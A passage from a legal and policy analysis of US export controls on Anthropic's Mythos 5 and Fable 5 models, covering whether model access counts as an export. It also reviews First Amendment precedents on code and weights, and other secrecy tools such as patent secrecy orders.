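On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Under the letter as written, a foreign engineer at Anthropic no longer needed a license to work with Mythos 5 but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

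Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he confirmed that neither model still needed a license, even for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against the reported technique, and it restored access on July 1.

### What the letter covered

Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote before the text was public that the order might cover the models' weights, their dangerous outputs, or any access to them at all. The central sentence is about exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" and doesn't mention access. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) lists the transactions the letter covered:

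- taking a model out of the United States
- moving it between foreign countries or within one
- releasing it to a foreign person in the United States

If "model" meant the weights, the letter would hardly have affected customers, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff.

The June 26 letter makes that reading difficult. It exempted a set of US organizations and their foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by restoring their access to Mythos 5. An organization that only sends questions to a hosted model wouldn't need an exemption from a rule about weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also interprets the June 12 letter as treating remote access as a release, and calls that position novel.

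### The two authorities Commerce cited

Commerce cited 50 USC 4817(b)(1), ECRA's provision on interim controls for emerging and foundational technologies. In a June 18 letter, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the section's usual interagency and public-comment process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

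Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because "is informed" letters don't necessarily follow the process for license applications. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires the agencies to identify a technology before Commerce imposes interim controls on it.

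The other authority, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to foreign persons from every country, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this section so broadly. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

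Commerce could reply that diversion can start in any country. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Norway, and Anthropic might never know. That risk is a decent reason to make Anthropic check its users more carefully, but a weaker reason to require a license before a Canadian lawyer can use the model to review a contract.

Under either argument, Commerce still has to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR and that using it is an export, because section 744.22(b) applies only to exports, reexports and transfers of such items.

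It could probably show that the weights are technology, since they are necessary to run the model. But Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identifies any item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models," though that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and wasn't written with AI in mind.

### Why access probably isn't a release

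To release technology, a company has to reveal it to someone. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. Treating that exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch," according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

BIS's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this view. In January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the position that a company could host software on a US server for foreign users without exporting it, as long as the users couldn't download the software or receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

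A hosted AI model closely fits that description. Mayer Brown adds that companies have widely relied on the three opinions and that BIS still posts them on its website.

The opinions aren't conclusive, because BIS can change how it interprets its own rules, although a court would probably expect a better explanation for the change than a private letter that never mentions the opinions. They also predate today's models. Much of the hosted software in 2009 returned the user's own data in a new form, as an online spreadsheet does, but a model can supply technical knowledge the user didn't have. The opinions don't protect a company that sends controlled technology to its users.

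### Distillation

The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will respond that using a model can be almost as good as having it, because a user can distill it by asking it a very large number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities this way.

Suppose the foreign team sent the researcher's hosted model 50,000 office tasks and recorded every screenshot and click. The team could then train a model downloaded from elsewhere to imitate those actions. It still wouldn't have her weights or reward code, but it might no longer need them.

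BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export, even though people can, with effort, recover source code from it. The essay compares this recovery to distillation and argues that access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because someone could distill the model.

The comparison helps Anthropic less with users abroad, because emailing object code to another country is an ordinary export. A better argument about those users is that someone distilling a model receives only its answers. The model trained on those answers is a new one, and most customers ask far too few questions to train a model. A rule aimed at distillation would limit how many answers each customer could collect, or ban training on them, regardless of the customer's nationality.

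The AI Diffusion Rule didn't control a closed model's answers. But when a developer trained a new model on those answers, the rule sometimes counted the operations used to generate them as part of the new model's training.

### When an answer is itself technology

Commerce has a stronger argument for controlling a model's individual answers. The EAR define technology by what the information is necessary for, regardless of who or what produced it. If a model explains how to make a controlled radar component, the explanation can be technology just as an engineer's email can. Rozenshtein gives the example of answers that help someone develop or use controlled equipment and software for cyberattacks. The developer can't argue that it released nothing, because the user sees the answer.

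This would support a license requirement for certain answers, but it fits the June order poorly. The letter named no controlled items that the models might help someone build. It restricted the models as a whole, so a request to translate a menu needed a license just as a request for help with a cyberattack did. Rozenshtein observes that Commerce would have to justify so broad a ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether they could was the fact in dispute. Also, most of the answers the order blocked didn't exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

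There is some evidence that models can produce controlled information. In a test described in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who used to assess for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and other military items. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

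The testers asked only plain questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more. But nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, and the institute describes the tests as a proof of concept. It also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders can't check the expert's judgment. The tests also don't show how often the EAR would cover an answer. The ITAR's public domain exclusion is narrower, so the ITAR can control information that the EAR would treat as published.

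If a model's answer is controlled, the exporter is probably the company that built and runs the model. The EAR describe the exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and the article argues that this fits the developer of a closed model better than the user, who is the recipient. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into giving the answer.

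Developers can't easily comply with a rule like this. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A model that refused every question near a controlled subject would be much less useful to engineers and students. The article recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for others. It also recommends that agencies consider whether foreign models already give the same answers.

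The researcher's laboratory would have less to worry about, because a model that fills in web forms mostly produces clicks and ordinary text. But if the foreign team used the model to operate chip-design software, the laboratory would have to consider whether the resulting design was controlled technology.

### Does the exclusion for published information help?

Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion for published information gave Anthropic "a plausible out." A chatbot subscription is a little like a journal subscription, which counts as publication, but chatbot subscribers never receive the model the way journal subscribers receive an article. Because they can't pass on the weights, it is hard to describe the weights as available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination." The argument for the exclusion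 is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Anthropic could still use the exclusion as a fallback. If users don't receive the model, the company hasn't released it to them. If Commerce insists that they do receive it, Commerce would have to explain why Anthropic hadn't published Fable 5 by making it available to nearly anyone. It might point to conditions in the company's terms of use, but it would be arguing that Anthropic gave the model to each user without making it available to the public.

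An individual answer isn't published just because the model is open to the public. The Just Security article argues that the model writes each answer for one person, while publishing means making something available to everyone. An answer that repeats published information is still outside the EAR. So if the foreign team asked a chatbot to summarize the researcher's paper, the developer would not export anything when the chatbot answered.

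An answer that combines scattered public facts into something new is harder to classify. According to the article, it doesn't necessarily qualify as published, even if every fact in it came from a public website. If a chatbot read her paper and wrote new reward code for the team, the code would usually be EAR99, so the developer wouldn't need a license to send it to a team in Norway.

### The Legion lawsuit

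Legion LegalTech, a US company whose platform relied on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion has employees in Canada, so the order affected its staff directly.

Legion claimed in its complaint, as summarized in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. Legion also disputed that access to a model is a release.

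Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. The government could now ask the court to dismiss the suit as moot, because there is no order left to cancel. Courts sometimes let such a case continue if the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and Legion has some evidence that the government could. At the July hearing, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." He was referring to developers that don't follow the voluntary process in a June 2026 executive order that lets them give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

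Without a ruling, a developer can't be sure whether a second letter would be lawful, but it would still have strong reasons to comply because the penalties are severe and a court might take months to decide. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish an entry in its temporary 0Y521 series with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models were a concern. That would replace private letters with a public rule, but it wouldn't by itself make access an export.

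### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license before a foreign entity uses a controlled item through a cloud network, as Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, according to the latest available copy of PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick's companion bill, introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee.

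Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. The bill is evidence of what the House believed five months before the Anthropic letter, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the authority. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has, and a bill passed by only one chamber doesn't change the law.

The bill would cover remote access to controlled items, but no entry on the Commerce Control List now appears to name model weights. Even if the bill became law, the foreign team could probably go on using the researcher's hosted model without a license unless BIS also imposed a control on the model itself.

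### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS's November 2026 rule deals with a different kind of remote access, in which a customer rents advanced chips and runs its own programs on them. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips, for example, might rent them in Malaysia.

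The new section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips and servers anywhere if the sender knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips between data centers that work as a single system.

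BIS attached the license requirement to the chip itself and made the requirement depend on whom the data center serves, so the agency didn't have to declare that renting out a chip counts as exporting it. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the cloud opinions but doesn't entirely overturn them.

The rule comes closest to regulating the rental service when the chips are already in place. Data centers that were serving such customers above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are contestable.

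The rule's main changes don't include a control on sending questions to a hosted model, and a Chinese company that asks an American chatbot for help isn't renting chips in the ordinary sense. But the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" such companies, so a data center operator that used more than 760 H100s to answer their questions would have reason to ask BIS whether the rule applied.

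If the foreign team were at a Norwegian company with a Norwegian parent, it could rent chips in Malaysia to run the researcher's public code without triggering this control. A Chinese team might be able to as well, because training a model to fill in web forms could take far fewer than 760 chips. But BIS would also count the data center's other customers from China and the other listed places toward the threshold, so the team's access could depend on how much computing power those customers were using.

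## How far does the First Amendment protect published methods, code and weights?

The First Amendment strongly protects a paper that explains a training method. It probably gives training code less protection, and it may not protect model weights at all. The closest precedents for applying export controls to any of the three are lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s and, later, over files for 3D-printed guns.

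BIS excludes published information from its rules, so the researcher doesn't need to rely on the First Amendment now. She would if BIS added an exception for AI code to that exclusion in section 734.7, as it has for encryption software and files for making guns.

### Prior restraint and the two levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking until the government lets them, instead of punishing them afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A rule requiring the researcher to get an export license before posting a paper would be a prior restraint.

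The government can overcome the presumption against blocking publication in an emergency. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb on similar grounds (*United States v. Progressive*).

A licensing system can survive a First Amendment challenge if it has enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time limit for any restraint and a quick decision by a court. It also required the censor, rather than the speaker, to go to court and prove its case.

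For other restrictions on speech, the level of scrutiny depends mostly on why the government is restricting the speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a rule that targets speech for its content, such as a ban on papers that criticize an AI law. The government must then show that the rule is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

Intermediate scrutiny applies when the government's purpose has nothing to do with the ideas expressed, as with a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts. The government then needs only an important interest and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. This is often called the O'Brien test, after a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards.

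### Karn: the book and the diskette

In February 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department replied that the book was outside the ITAR. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and he sued after the department classified it as a defense article.

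In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim was to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages, regardless of any ideas the code expressed. He also found it rational to treat the diskette differently from the book containing the same code, since typing in the printed code would take time and effort.

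Karn had pointed out that the code was already available abroad and on the internet. Richey refused to consider whether this made the control pointless, because he thought the president should make that foreign policy judgment. If other courts followed him, the government could restrict electronic copies of a training method that anyone can already download.

No appeals court endorsed that reasoning. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and in 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Commerce loosened the rules in January 2000, and Karn let the case end as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes."

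### Bernstein: source code as scientific expression

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He also wrote a paper on the method and, later, instructions in English that translated the program line by line. He submitted the program and paper to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him he needed a license to export any of this material. It dropped its claim over the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued.

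Bernstein won in the trial court. When Commerce took over export controls on encryption, he extended his suit to the EAR and won again. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program has translated it. They also objected that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, so the government's argument would let it license speech too.

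They then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost couldn't go to court.

The government had argued that it was regulating only exports. The judges replied that Bernstein's right to speak was at stake, and that losing a foreign audience restricts that right. This reasoning would help the researcher answer the argument that she can still share her work with other Americans.

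The Bernstein decision was narrow. The majority said that much software is surely not expressive, and it left open whether object code is speech and whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people who get it never want to read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge only the way the rules applied to his own work.

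The Ninth Circuit's May 1999 opinion in *Bernstein*, which people still cite for the idea that code is speech, is no longer binding. On September 30, 1999, the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), and the case went back to the trial court.

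Bernstein kept challenging the export rules after they were loosened in January 2000. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer assured the judge that regulators didn't want collaborating researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm." The judge relied on such promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She left Bernstein free to return to court if the government made a concrete threat against him (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

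### Junger: protected, but open to regulation

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a license for an electronic copy if it included the controlled software.

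In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversing a trial judge who had ruled that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that what the code can do matters only when a court decides how far the government may regulate it.

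The judges indicated that intermediate scrutiny would apply and that national security could outweigh Junger's interest in publishing. But the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would "in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way."

Because Commerce changed the rules after oral argument, the court sent the case back without deciding whether Junger could challenge them or whether they were constitutional. *Junger* is still binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, including Ohio and Michigan.

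*Junger* is much more useful to the researcher than *Karn*, because a court following *Karn* wouldn't ask whether restricting her own copy of the code prevents any harm. Under *Junger*, the government would have to show that it does, and it would struggle to do so if the code is already public.

### The notice rule, and whether it could fit AI code

The government ended most of the dispute over encryption by changing the rules before a higher court could settle it. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code on a public website without a license if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped this notice requirement for code that uses only standard encryption methods.

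A similar rule for AI code would be much easier to defend than a license requirement. Officials couldn't refuse permission or delay a paper, because the author would just post the code and send an email. The government would also get a record of new methods without searching for them.

The benefit to the government is less clear. Officials would learn about a training method when everyone else did, so the notice wouldn't keep the method from spreading. If they required notice a month before posting so that they could object, the rule would again be a prior restraint.

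BIS would also have to define which code requires notification. Encryption software already had an entry on the control list, but training code has none. A definition that covered every reinforcement learning repository would flood BIS with emails, especially if authors had to report each update. The government's lawyer conceded in 2002 that regulators didn't want that from cryptographers.

An author could object that the notice is compelled speech. The AI company xAI has made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but warned that xAI might still win, and the company appealed. A notice rule would probably be safer from this challenge than AB 2013, because emailing a web address to BIS reveals much less than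 a summary of training data.

A notice rule might be more useful for open weights than for code. The federal government's voluntary review of new AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. With a notice, officials would at least know which models to test, though only after anyone could download them.

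### Defense Distributed and the gun files

Files for 3D-printed guns are a harder test of whether functional files are speech, because a printer can turn them into a weapon with little human effort. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The company sued in 2015.

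In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit voted two to one against letting the company repost the files while the case continued. The majority didn't decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that if the company posted them and later lost, nobody could take them back, whereas a delay would harm the company only temporarily. The copies already on other websites didn't change the result. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she considered the department's order a prior restraint.

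The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on administrative law grounds. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department, and BIS added its exception for published firearm files. The Ninth Circuit allowed the move in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. Neither court decided whether the files were speech.

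States have also restricted such files on their own. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, but the courts spent years deciding whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about delay, a judge who was unsure whether model weights were speech might keep them offline until the case ended, because weights are as hard to recall as gun files. A model delayed two years could be worthless by the time its developer won, because the field moves so fast.

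### The paper and the training code

The researcher's paper has the best case for protection. It explains an idea to people in ordinary language and equations, and it can't run on a computer. Even in the 1990s, the State Department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper, and the Ninth Circuit panel considered his English instructions closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code.

A license requirement for papers on training computer-use models would single them out by subject, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny as well as the presumption against prior restraints. The government would have to prove that a paper on training a model to fill in web forms, for example, posed a grave and immediate danger. It would have a better chance with a paper that gave working instructions for an AI system to attack the power grid, but that case would still be difficult.

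Her tuning notes are similar once she publishes them. A list of settings that worked is information from one person to another, even though it is mostly numbers.

Training code also has a good claim to First Amendment protection, because researchers read each other's code to learn details that a paper leaves out. The researcher's reward code, for instance, shows exactly what she counts as completing a task. But most people who download a training repository probably want to run it, and Nelson made the same point about encryption code.

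How complete the code is could also matter. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. The Ninth Circuit panel cited this as evidence that Bernstein was expressing an idea rather than shipping a product. A short reward function published to illustrate a paper looks a lot like Snuffle. A full repository that a company can run on its own chips looks more like a product, although it may teach other researchers more.

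A court would most likely treat the repository as speech and apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger*. The Second Circuit took that approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It upheld an order against posting the program, even though copies were already widespread online, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could therefore win a case about public code. Under *Junger*, though, it would need evidence of real harm, whereas the court in *Karn* deferred to the president's judgment about the diskette.

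### Are weights speech?

Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than published methods or code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which work mainly as instructions to a machine.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that model weights rarely meet the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. The essay's reasoning is that people don't write the weights and can't read them. Experts needed months and large amounts of computing power even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

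The essay defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have restricted the release of weights if the developer couldn't rule out certain catastrophic uses. The essay argued that such a restriction regulates weights for what they do, and compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. But the essay accepted that a law against AI systems criticizing the government would be unconstitutional.

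Paradis argued the opposite in 2024, also in Lawfare. He wrote that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves, which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny. He accepted that the point was contestable.

Paradis's argument works better for a chatbot than for the researcher's model, which mostly produces clicks. The broader argument for protecting weights doesn't depend on what a model produces. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned pharmacy records that companies sold as data, the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech. A developer could argue that a file of weights is also information, and that other researchers study it to learn how the model works.

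This argument is serious but seems less persuasive than the argument from function. People read pharmacy records for the facts in them, while nearly everyone who downloads weights wants to run the model. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude in *Securing the Weights* that weights shouldn't receive First Amendment protection.

The government could still lose a case about weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If a rule covered both the weights and the paper that describes them, a court could strike down the whole rule because of the paper. The Ninth Circuit panel refused to rewrite the encryption rules sentence by sentence to save the lawful parts.

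### Speech safeguards in a licensing system for weights

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections.

Suppose BIS required a license before a laboratory published weights that could help someone build a biological weapon. Following the *Freedman* safeguards, BIS could define the dangerous capability in advance, decide within 30 days, and then either allow the release or go to court and prove the danger. A judge could examine classified evidence in private.

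The system would then have a good chance of surviving even if a court later decided that weights were speech. The safeguards would make the government somewhat slower and less flexible, but it could still use a short, fixed restraint to stop a release before the weights became impossible to recall.

People who see weights as a functional product could reply that this gives developers rights they don't have, since the government doesn't go to court each time it refuses a license for a missile part. They could also cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores content needs clear standards and access to a court, but not the full set of safeguards. That decision weakens part of the reasoning in *Bernstein*, and it would help BIS if a court accepted that a control on weights ignored content.

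BIS's current powers fall short of even that lower standard in some respects. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a laboratory would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims or argue that BIS had exceeded its authority. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied until further notice and included no standard for lifting it. A similar order barring a laboratory from publishing weights would have most of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules, if a court considered the weights speech.

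### The Berman Amendment

Congress has protected information directly in one of the main foreign trade statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and it is the legal basis for most Treasury sanctions. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and later broadened, bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings, in any format.

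In 2020, two federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked the Commerce Department's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok.

It does not cover some information that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Treasury also applies it only to material that already exists. The researcher's published paper would qualify, but new advice from her to a team in a sanctioned country probably would not.

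ECRA has no equivalent, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order points out. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, an older export statute had lapsed and the EAR depended on IEEPA. When Commerce took over encryption controls, Karn could therefore argue that IEEPA itself barred it from controlling his source code, though his case ended before a court ruled on the argument. Exporters can no longer easily make that argument because the EAR have rested mainly on ECRA since 2018.

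The essay compares the Berman Amendment with section 734.7 because both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. But BIS can rewrite section 734.7 itself, while only Congress can repeal the Berman Amendment. If BIS extended its rules to published training code, a researcher would have no similar statutory protection and would have to bring a constitutional case.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The answers fit that description better than the model does. But the Berman Amendment, which protects such materials, limits the president's powers under IEEPA, and Commerce had cited ECRA.

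## Which laws can restrict information before or after it is public?

Several US laws can stop someone from publishing a training method, but each applies only to certain people, such as those who work with government secrets, apply for a patent or have signed an agreement. Once the method is public, the laws that still apply mostly restrict helping others use it. For example, a US engineer can break the law by explaining a public paper to a foreign missile program.

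The table shows how six legal tools might apply to the researcher's recipe.

| Tool | What it attaches to | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns or controls | Only if she did the work for the government | Still binds people with security clearances |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and materials | Only if the recipe contains such data | The same |
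| Invention secrecy order | A patent application | Only if she applies for a patent | Can't withdraw a published paper |
| Contract | A promise to get approval first | Yes, if she made one | Penalties for her, but not for readers |
| ITAR defense services | Help with a defense article | Yes | Yes |
| EAR section 744.6 | Help for weapons programs and some military intelligence bodies | Yes | Yes |

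### Classified information and nuclear data

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A private laboratory's training recipe normally meets none of these conditions. But if the researcher had written her reward code under a contract with an intelligence agency, the agency could classify the code, which would prevent her from publishing it.

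Under the order, a leak doesn't end classification. If someone posted the classified code online, employees with security clearances would still have to treat it as secret. Prosecutors could try to use the Espionage Act against an outsider who republished it, but they have rarely brought such cases.

The Atomic Energy Act is broader in one respect, because it covers information that the government never owned. In the 1946 version, "restricted data" included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless officials decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers call such data "born secret," because the restriction applies from the moment someone works it out, even privately and without public money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the act as a precedent for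 restricting AI research.

The government tested this idea in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified material, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He feared that the article could help another country build a bomb sooner, and he thought that wrongly allowing publication would be far worse than delaying it.

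That September, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case as moot, and the magazine ran the article in November. Because no appeals court ruled on the injunction, it is still unresolved whether the government can constitutionally restrict nuclear data that private citizens produce, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

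The act doesn't cover the researcher's recipe, since a method for filling in web forms contains no nuclear data. Congress could create a similar category for AI methods, but they would be much harder to restrict than nuclear weapons knowledge was in 1946, when most of it was inside government projects. Companies and universities in many countries already know how to train AI models, and they publish much of what they learn.

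### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A private inventor can lose the right to publish by applying for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office doesn't publish the application, grant the patent, or forward an international application. An order can also forbid the inventor to disclose the invention elsewhere or use it.

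The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the official figures through fiscal year 2024. The federation, a nonprofit, tracks government secrecy.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
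| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures come from less authoritative sources. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web essay evidently updated after 2024, gives the counts of new and lifted orders. Adding the new orders to the official 2024 total and subtracting the lifted ones gives the 2025 total. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patents, gives the same total and the count for private inventors.

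The increase in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 of the new orders, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113. The Patent Office labeled 145 of that year's orders as export control cases and 94 as classified. None of the year's 356 new orders were imposed on private inventors, so the increase is weak evidence about the risk to someone like the researcher.

The figures don't break down the inventions by field, so it is unclear how many orders involve AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government hadn't released its criteria either. Orders can cover software methods, since the government has imposed hundreds of them on cryptography patents over the decades, according to Scher and colleagues.

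A researcher can avoid patent secrecy orders by not applying for a patent. AI laboratories often keep a training method as a trade secret or publish it, and neither requires a patent application. A researcher who wants a patent can also publish first, because US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply. An agency could then put a secrecy order on the application, but other people would already have copies of the paper.

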